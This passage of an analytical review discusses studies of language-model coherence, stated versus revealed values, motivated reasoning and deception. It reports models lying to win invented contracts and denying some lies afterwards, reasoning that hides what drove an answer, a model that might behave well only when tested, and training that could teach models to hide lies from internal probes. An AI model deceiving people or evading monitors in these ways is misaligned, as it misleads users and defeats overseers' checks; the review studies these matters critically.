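Sohl-Dickstein later joined a study that used measurements instead of opinions. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked a language model the same question many times and split its error into bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average.

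error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

A model that makes the same mistake every time has an error-incoherence of 0%. Hägele and colleagues compare such consistent mistakes to pursuing the wrong goal, and errors that come from variance to being a hot mess.

Error-incoherence can rise while a model improves, as it does with these invented figures.

| | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
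|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 20% |
| Newer model | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 75% |

The newer model has a fifth of the older model's error, and its answers vary slightly less. Its error-incoherence is higher only because its bias fell faster than its variance.

The study's programming tasks make this clearer. Automatic tests check the model's code, and each test scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the code passes a test with probability p, the average score falls short of 1 by 1 − p. The squared bias is then (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, so

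error-incoherence = p(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p) = p

On a single test, error-incoherence equals the success rate, so a model that passes nine times in ten scores 90%. Over several tests, we divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors, so a model that always passes half the tests and always fails the rest scores 0%. A rise in error-incoherence can therefore mean that a model has gone from always failing to sometimes succeeding.

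### Longer reasoning, larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which write out their reasoning before they answer. To compare models of different sizes, they used the Qwen3 family, whose models have up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question.

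The clearest result was that error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions, for every model and type of task. In one extreme example, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about being disconnected on almost every attempt.

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain this. To control for it, Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but had clearly higher error-incoherence. But when the researchers used a setting that lets models reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. They suspect the setting gives models more chance to correct their mistakes.

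Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose noisily. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models didn't show the rise on the hardest general-knowledge questions. Across the Qwen3 results, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

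Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got bigger, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers concluded that larger networks learned what to aim for more quickly than they learned to reach it reliably. But the training scored each predicted step rather than whether the network reached the lowest point. Scoring the final result might have done more to teach the networks to correct their own errors.

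Averaging several answers also reduces variance. Using 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question, the researchers confirmed that averaging E answers divides the variance by about E and doesn't change the bias. If we average three answers from the newer model in the table, its variance falls from 0.03 to 0.01 and its error-incoherence from 75% to 50%. Averaging works for exam questions, but not for actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a database.

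### Is this really incoherence?

The online critique *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objected that error-incoherence has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence. A broken program that gives the same answer to everything scores 0%, which counts as perfectly coherent. A model that almost never errs could score nearly 100% if its few errors were random, even though it might be very good at pursuing a goal that harms people.

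The critique also distinguishes a lack of ability from a tendency to pursue the wrong goal. A student who always gives the same wrong answer in a chemistry exam has a misconception, but we wouldn't say he was aiming at the wrong answer. Most of the study's tasks had a similar problem because they tested models' abilities rather than their goals. The safety questions came closer to testing goals, but they only asked models what they would do.

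The critique also objected that the paper emphasised the cases where larger models did worse, although error-incoherence stayed level or fell with size in most experiments. It added that the results are weak evidence about far more capable systems. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) later reanalysed the study's raw data and found that most conventional measures of consistency showed the opposite trend to error-incoherence.

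In reply to *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the paper's authors said that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that some of the writing did overstate what the results meant for superintelligence. The author suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The paper now uses "error-incoherence", and Hägele and colleagues also revised the accompanying blog post, changing "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" to "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent". The revised post also acknowledges that the method needs tasks with clear right answers, which limits what it can reveal about hidden goals.

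One author still argued in the online discussion that measurements are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments, because trends in small AI systems have often continued in much larger ones. The author added that if a system consistently deceived people in pursuit of its own goal, the deception would show up as bias. This is true only if the system misbehaves during the test, since one that behaves well whenever it might be under test makes no errors to classify.

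The finding about longer reasoning also has another possible explanation, even when we compare attempts at the same question. A short argument may plausibly lead to only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one could lead to any of them. If so, the extra variance comes from the questions and is little evidence about the models.

### What newer models do

Developers have since replaced the models that Hägele and colleagues tested in the summer of 2025. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that Claude Mythos Preview could complete about half of tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. A model that kept losing track of its goal could hardly do this, but Mythos Preview's failures might still be mostly random.

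*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), in which models attempted each programming task five times, gives some of the most recent figures on consistency. It measures how much a model's score varies between attempts at the same task, but not what share of the model's error comes from this variation.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts with full marks | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Tasks with full marks at least once | 47 | 36 |
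| Tasks with full marks all five times | 9 | 15 |
| Typical spread between attempts | 13.6 points | 7.3 points |

Claude Opus 5.5 got full marks slightly more often than GPT-6 Astra but was much less consistent. Claude Fable 5.1, which got full marks on fewer than one attempt in eleven, was the least consistent model, with a spread of 16.9 points. So in these results, the more successful of two models was not always the more consistent.

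Two earlier studies of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, fit parts of the hot mess theory. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to solve a problem. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that agents from 11 model families gradually drifted from the steps that usually led to success. This drift could plausibly make failures more varied on longer tasks.

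Other results suggest that models tend to repeat their mistakes. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, collected 20 answers to each question and looked at the questions where the most common answer was wrong. Models tended to repeat the same wrong answer, and larger models and those designed for reasoning did so more. But this selection leaves out questions that a model usually gets right and occasionally gets wrong. A good model may make most of its random errors on those questions, so a larger model could repeat its errors on some questions and still have a higher error-incoherence overall.

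*MortarBench* (2026) gave models two versions of each question about mortgage applications. Google's Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to get one version wrong when it got the other wrong as when it got the other right. *MortarBench* concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs rather than chance.

That doesn't follow, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model guesses on the hardest tenth of the questions, where its guesses are wrong half the time, and makes random slips on 1% of the rest. If it gets one version of a question wrong, it will get the other version wrong 43% of the time, because the question was probably one of the hard ones. If it gets the first version right, it will get the other wrong 3.6% of the time. The ratio is about 12, higher than Gemini's, although this model has no false beliefs.

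### Do models rank outcomes consistently?

All these studies measure how a model's answers or results vary when it repeats a task. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, came closer to testing coherence, meaning whether a model's choices fit one stable ranking. They wrote 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them.

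They then looked for a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the model wants it. Because choices vary, they gave each outcome x a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

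This formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% if choices were random. The value larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average value of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time.

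Newer models give similar results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven of them in four areas, including countries and policies. The fitted rankings correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them, and never less than 88.9%.

Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders, so a broken model that always answered "A" would seem to have no preferences. The same model would be perfectly coherent by the error-incoherence measure. Models could therefore rank outcomes more consistently as they grow while a larger share of their errors becomes random.

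The rankings could arise without pressure to avoid cycles. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' rankings are also more similar to one another, which they suggest is because the models learn from much the same text. People mostly write about losing a child as worse than losing a parrot, so a model that imitates their writing well will reproduce much of that ranking.

The study also found that larger models' choices between money now and money later fitted a hyperbola better. People whose choices follow this curve often change their minds as a reward gets closer. But the models only chose between $1,000 immediately and another sum after a delay, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would change their minds too.

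### When the question changes

A stable ranking should stay the same under changes that don't affect what the options mean. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Mazeika's rankings do hold up under translation into seven languages, different phrasing and the addition of unrelated text, but models' preferences change with the setting in which people use them. Wording did matter in *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025), which found that models gave inconsistent answers about moral values when researchers phrased each question in several ways.

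When a model preferred one option to another, Ajayi and colleagues (2026) improved the feature that had made that option attractive. The model should still have preferred it, but models at every level of capability often didn't. If an agent chooses a holiday over a bicycle but the bicycle over a longer holiday, the simplest explanation is that it wasn't choosing based on how much it wanted a holiday.

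Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, seemed to value lives in some countries more than in others. When Khan and colleagues (2025) added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. A model that has to answer "A" or "B" may choose based on a trivial association with a country's name, and researchers will record that choice as a preference. A forced choice also can't reveal whether a model's preferences are incomplete, which matters because an agent with incomplete preferences can still avoid money pumps.

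Even a stable preference ranking might have little effect on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports that models' preferences often don't motivate them.

### Contradictions on clear questions

Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions with high stakes or obvious answers. They chose such questions because a model can vary its answers to an ambiguous question, or its choices between things it doesn't care about, without being incoherent. They asked each model every question 20 times and let it answer in its own words, so a model that always said it had no preference counted as consistent. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted the 20 answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together.

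If a share p of the answers takes each position, the spread is

H = −Σ p ln p

and e^H gives the effective number of positions. Twenty answers that split evenly between two positions give 2, while a split of 19 to 1 gives about 1.2. The leading OpenAI and Anthropic models averaged about 1.06. Depending on the model, they took the same position all 20 times on 71–94% of questions.

Using one AI model to judge others is risky, but a smaller model produced similar groupings, and the judge correctly sorted artificial sets of answers. Graham and colleagues don't claim that these results prove the leading models coherent, because they designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions. The test also compares only a model's answers to the same question, so it wouldn't detect a preference cycle across several questions.

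The same test found much more incoherence in models further trained on a narrow task. Researchers often use such models to study how AI systems might come to pursue bad goals. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave a consistent description of itself 20 times, but a version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible ones. Another version had learned harmless facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography. It often answered as Hitler when users asked who it was, but was just as likely to name him when they asked "Who am I?"

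Overall, the narrowly trained versions had between 1.1 and 2.3 times as many effective positions. The two least consistent also scored 16 and 20 points lower on a school arithmetic test, so the training may have damaged them more generally. Adding ordinary examples to the training data restored consistency in the versions where Graham and colleagues tried it, though they ran only a few trials. The narrow training did not penalise a model for contradicting itself on other subjects, and it made a fairly consistent model less consistent.

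## Does training open a gap between what models say and what they do?

A model can answer a question the same way twenty times and still not act on its answer. If it always ranked honesty above profit but always advised shopkeepers to hide the faults in their goods, it would pass any test that repeats one question at a time, even though its advice contradicted its stated ranking.

Imitation could produce such a gap. Language models learn from text written by people, who praise thrift in essays and describe impulse buys in messages to friends. A model that continues each kind of text as people usually would will recommend thrift when asked about principles, but buy on impulse when it plays a shopper. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, expected models to depart from their stated principles partly for this reason.

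The gap could also arise because raters see what a model says more easily than what it does. If raters reward an AI sales agent for promising each customer the cheapest phone contract, and its owner rewards it for signing them up for a more expensive one, training will strengthen both behaviours. In 2023, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks applied Trivers's ideas to AI as part of an argument that competition would favour selfish systems.

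Researchers could separate the effects of imitation and reward by testing the same model at several stages of training. Imitation should produce a gap before any judge has rated the model, while reward should widen the gap as training goes on, mostly in the direction judges like. The main studies tested finished models, so they are better evidence about whether the gap exists than about whether training opened it.

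### General principles and particular cases

Gu and colleagues wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and several concrete cases for each. They asked each general question in ten wordings. A model's deviation is |q − p|, where p is the probability that it endorses a principle in general and q is the probability that it picks the option that fits the principle in the concrete cases. A model that endorses a principle in nine of the ten wordings but follows it in half the cases scores 0.4.

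OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 0.371 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.355. The researchers left out Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it stayed neutral on about 84% of the general questions in most categories.

Some of the answers look very human. GPT-4.1 agreed that employees' pay should depend on how much they contribute. When a colleague who had contributed 5% less than others asked for equal bonuses, the model answered that he wanted to maximise his pay. When the prompt put the model in that employee's place, it answered that performance was hard to measure. But it was playing a part, and plenty of real employees make that excuse, so imitation could explain the answer even though the model had no bonus to gain.

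Other cases are less clearly contradictions. GPT-4.1 said that people put looks before money when they choose a partner. Playing a man called Peter, it chose the better-looking woman, but playing a woman called Kate, it chose the richer man. This may not be a contradiction, because a claim about people in general doesn't determine what Kate would choose. The model's explanation of her choice is more interesting, because it cited compatibility and didn't mention her sex, although the researchers had changed only the sexes between the two scenarios.

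Part of the deviation may also be due to chance. A model whose answers vary between attempts, as the studies of error-incoherence found, will rarely produce exactly the same percentages on two sets of questions.

### How the answer options change the gap

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested whether the gap depends on the answers a model is free to give. They used 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. To find a model's stated ranking, they asked it which of two values mattered more. To find its revealed ranking, they gave it 3,000 dilemmas and recorded which values its choices favoured. They compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation:

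ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ n(n² − 1)

Here d is the difference between a value's two ranks, and n is the number of values. Identical rankings give a ρ of 1, unrelated rankings give about 0, and reversed rankings give −1. With 16 values, swapping the first and last in one ranking lowers ρ from 1 to 0.34.

| Where models could answer "equal" or "depends" | Agreement between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Varied widely, about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
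| Only in the abstract comparisons | Much higher, about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| In both | Near zero or negative for many models |

As in the comparisons of lives in different countries, a forced choice may record a preference where a model has none. Letting models answer neutrally keeps such choices out of the stated ranking. But many models answered so many of the dilemmas neutrally that the remaining choices were too few to rank 16 values reliably.

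So a correlation near zero doesn't show that models act against their principles. The 0.7 figure isn't strong evidence that they follow them either, because it excludes every abstract comparison on which the model didn't commit to an answer, which was 48% to 100% of them, depending on the model.

The method also affects whether more capable models have smaller gaps. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, the more capable ones had more consistent rankings when only the abstract comparisons allowed neutral answers (a correlation of 0.58). The other two methods showed no clear relationship.

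Mahajan and colleagues then put each model's own stated ranking into its instructions before it faced the dilemmas. This rarely improved agreement between the ranking and the model's choices, and it often made agreement worse, including for all the Claude models. That suggests the models weren't breaking their principles only because nothing had reminded them. A list of 16 values may be hard to apply. In an earlier study they cite, similar reminders improved agreement by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six.

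### Ten models that choose alike

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared models with people. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two language models write possible actions, each expressing one of ten values, such as security, power or benevolence. Ten models, five American and five Chinese, chose among four actions at a time. The models also filled in a standard questionnaire about the same ten values, as did 47 people who passed the attention checks.

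The models chose almost identically, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The "divergent action" in the paper's subtitle refers to the weak link between what each model endorsed on the questionnaire and what it chose, not to disagreement among models. The correlation between endorsements and choices averaged 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people, but with only ten values to correlate, the difference means very little.

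A weak link between questionnaire answers and choices doesn't necessarily mean that anyone broke a standard. Someone who rates kindness above security may still choose the cautious option when the question is about a pension. The average choices of models and people correlated at 0.99, which suggests that much of the outcome depended on the situations and on how the two models had written the actions. Rewording the prompts also changed the questionnaire scores more than the choices, by an average of 9.3% compared with 2.5%.

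In another experiment, four models were asked to pick the action that best expressed a given value, and were right 88.7% of the time. They did slightly worse when asked to play someone who held that value strongly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell the most, by up to 6.6%. Huang and colleagues call this resistance to role-play, and treat it as another gap between knowing and doing. But ambitious people don't always choose the most ambitious option, so part of the drop may reflect accurate role-play.

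### Answers that come before the reasons

A model's written reasoning can omit what produced its answer. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others, can produce motivated reasoning.

*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) looked for motivated reasoning in the internal activity of three small open models. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that named one option. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given already, or a label in the data. If the model switched to the hinted option, the paper counted its reasoning as motivated. Models seldom switched to an option the hint hadn't named, so the extra words alone don't explain the changes.

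The researchers left out cases where the written reasoning mentioned the hint. They then trained probes, small programs that classify patterns of internal activity, to predict which answers would switch. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes had a 65% to 82% chance of rating a random motivated case above a random case of another kind. Guessing would score 50%.

Another probe was used to identify the hinted option while the model was reasoning. In one test with an expert's hint, its accuracy was 99% at the start, little better than chance in the middle, and 95% near the end. The model's reasoning here is a little like the work of Kurzban's press secretary, who explains decisions that somebody else has made. But information about the hint was also present when the model ignored the hint, so its presence doesn't prove that it caused the answer.

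Calling the hint a motive is also a stretch, since no model had anything to gain from choosing B. A student who hears that an expert favours B has some reason to choose it, and the student's fault is in not mentioning the expert. The probes may partly have detected uncertainty, since a model that is unsure is probably easier to sway. This explanation fits the results, in which the models resisted hints most often on algebra problems and followed them much more often on common-sense questions.

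### Lying to win a contract

A model in a competition has something to gain, at least in the sense that it is instructed to win. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), models bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. In one, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000, but neither bidder can honestly offer both. One charges at least $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500.

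OpenAI's GPT-4o played both the client, which was shown only what the bidders wrote, and an auditor, which had access to the bidders' real prices and times and counted their lies. After a bidding session, a model reviewed the session and rewrote its own instructions once. The model learned this way without any change to its parameters, so it wasn't trained in the usual sense.

| Before → after the rewrite | Qwen3-Max, lying allowed | Qwen3-Max, lying not mentioned | GPT-5, lying not mentioned |
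|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 0.12 → 0.56 | 0.08 → 0.44 | 0.06 → 0.48 |
| Share of contests with a lie | 0.94 → 0.98 | 0.88 → 0.94 | 0.94 → 0.98 |
| Share of turns with a lie | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.52 → 0.68 | 0.64 → 0.78 |
| Lies per contest | 3.88 → 3.82 | 3.62 → 3.74 | 3.46 → 3.92 |

Qwen3-Max, a model from Alibaba, was already lying in nearly every contest before it had learned anything, although Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges spontaneously under competition. The model's lies became more widespread, though not more numerous when the instructions allowed lying. Its win rate rose far more than any measure of its lying, so better salesmanship could account for much of the improvement.

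The starting win rates are also oddly low. When a client must choose between two bidders, bidders should win half the time on average, but with lying allowed, the six models averaged 7% as the first bidder and 3% as the second. If something other than poor bidding kept those rates down, Qwen learned less than its rise to 56% suggests.

In a smaller test, some models received advice to be truthful before they rewrote their instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro then won every contest. The advice reduced the share of turns that contained a lie to about 40%, but Gemini still told more than five lies per contest, so its success doesn't show that an honest bidder could win.

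### Thinking before lying

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) report what looks like the opposite result in *Think Before You Lie*. They asked models to recommend an honest or a deceptive action when honesty had a downside. For example, a manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and if you correct him, you lose a raise of anywhere from $1,000 to $100,000.

Models that had to answer immediately leaned towards honesty about 80% of the time. They were more honest when they reasoned first, and generally more so the longer they reasoned. People seem to do the reverse. Yuan and colleagues cite experiments in which time pressure made people more honest.

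To explain the effect, the researchers reworded the dilemma, asked again, or added noise to the models' internal activity. Deceptive recommendations flipped much more often than honest ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest that honest answers occupy a larger and more stable region of a model's possible internal states, so long reasoning is likely to end there.

We would expect some of this difference by chance. If a model recommends honesty 80% of the time and a disturbance just makes it choose afresh, 80% of its deceptive answers will flip but only 20% of its honest ones. This wouldn't explain why reasoning raises the overall share of honest answers, so that main finding holds even if the proposed explanation is wrong.

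The two experiments differ in almost every way that matters for honesty.

| | Bidding for contracts | Advice on dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| The model's task | To win | To recommend an option |
| Rival | Another model | None |
| What changes | Its instructions, after a session of bidding | How long it reasons before answering |
| What deception can bring | The contract | Nothing for the model |
| What the researchers count | False claims | Recommendations |

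The results are compatible. A bidder profits from a lie that the client can't check, then revises its instructions based on the result. An adviser gets no result to learn from, and it doesn't lose the raise when it recommends telling the truth. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a model's recommendation may differ from what it would do under pressure.

Reasoning doesn't seem to keep models honest when they are told to win. When Ying and colleagues allowed lying, the three models designed for reasoning lied in 90–98% of contests before any rewriting, and the other three in 92–94%. A better comparison would vary only how long the same models reasoned in the same contests. Letting the client check some of the claims would show whether the risk of exposure deters models from lying, as it deters the neighbours at the flood bank.

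### Is an excuse cheaper than a change?

The software engineer Aditya Kulkarni, in *The Computational Case for Hypocrisy*, uses AI to explain why people justify their behaviour instead of changing it. His wife once caught him eating chocolate cake while he was on a low-carb diet. He told her he needed the energy for a run, which he hadn't planned until he said it. Kulkarni argues that the appetite for sugar is so connected to the rest of the brain that evolution couldn't remove it without damaging something else, and that a system for making excuses could evolve more easily.

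His model for this is low-rank adaptation, a method that engineers use to modify a trained network cheaply. A network stores much of what it has learned in large grids of numbers. Instead of changing every number in a d × d grid W, engineers add the product of two thin grids:

W′ = W + BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns, so the change needs only 2dr new numbers instead of d². If d is 4,096 and r is 8, that is 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4%.

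Kulkarni is right that retraining can damage models, and it seems to have damaged the narrowly trained ones that contradicted themselves. But training on ordinary examples restored consistency where researchers tried it, so retraining needn't be as destructive as he suggests.

The larger problem is that a small patch can change what a system does as well as what it says. Engineers use low-rank adaptation to change how a model performs a task, not just how it describes its performance. If evolution could easily add a system that explains why someone ate the cake, it could perhaps have added one that stops them from eating it. A reader of Kulkarni's post made a similar point about a wolf pup that gets beaten up for being too aggressive and learns to hold back in some situations, although it is still an aggressive wolf.

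Kulkarni also compares excuses to safety training, which he says leaves a forbidden response in the middle layers of a network and suppresses it near the output. Even if this is accurate, the suppression is closer to self-control than to hypocrisy, because a chatbot acts by answering, and it hasn't given the harmful answer.

Whether an excuse causes less loss than changing the drive also depends on how long the behaviour continues. Suppose changing a drive causes a loss of 15 units, including the damage to other abilities. Making an excuse causes a loss of only 1 unit, but the behaviour continues and does 2 units of harm a year. The total loss from the excuse is smaller for the first seven years and larger after that.

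The conjecture may therefore help explain why old drives survive, but it can't explain why the patch produces excuses without including the social benefits of looking good. Researchers could test whether making excuses requires less change to a model than following a rule does. They could train one copy to follow a rule and another to break it and give acceptable reasons, then compare how large r has to be and how much each copy loses on other tasks. If Kulkarni is right, the copy that makes excuses should need a smaller r and lose less.

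### What carries over from people

The part of the human explanation that depends on the audience applies best to models. A bidder can win a contract with a false promise if the client sees only the promise, and the bidder doesn't need genes or a childhood to do this. Like people, models also give reasons that leave out the real cause, as GPT-4.1 did for Kate.

There is much less evidence that models have a private interest in the gap. The man who sells a car with a failing gearbox wants the buyer's money for himself, whatever anyone has told him to do, whereas the bidding models pursued contracts because they were instructed to. The studies of values measured whether two rankings agreed, but not whether the differences favoured the model. Stronger evidence would be a model that kept pursuing the same thing in many settings, without instructions, while professing a standard that forbids it.

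The evidence that models hold beliefs hidden from themselves is also weak. Ying and colleagues asked the bidding models whether they had lied and compared their answers with the auditor's. Models that had rewritten their instructions freely, or after advice to be truthful, admitted every lie. Only models encouraged to deceive failed to admit some of their lies, about 30% for Gemini and Qwen. The researchers describe this as self-deception. But these models had been told that winning mattered more than ethics, so they could have been lying again or could have decided to call the lie a tactic.

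Trivers's theory gives little reason to expect self-deception in these contests, because a bidder that needs 21 days can write "14 days" as smoothly as an honest one, without the hesitation or blush that may expose a human liar. Probes could change this, because they pick up signs of lying in a model's internal activity that don't appear in its text. If developers penalised every lie that a probe detected, training might favour models whose internal activity no longer revealed the lie. By Pinker's standard, this would be self-deception only if the model also kept the truth somewhere inside it.
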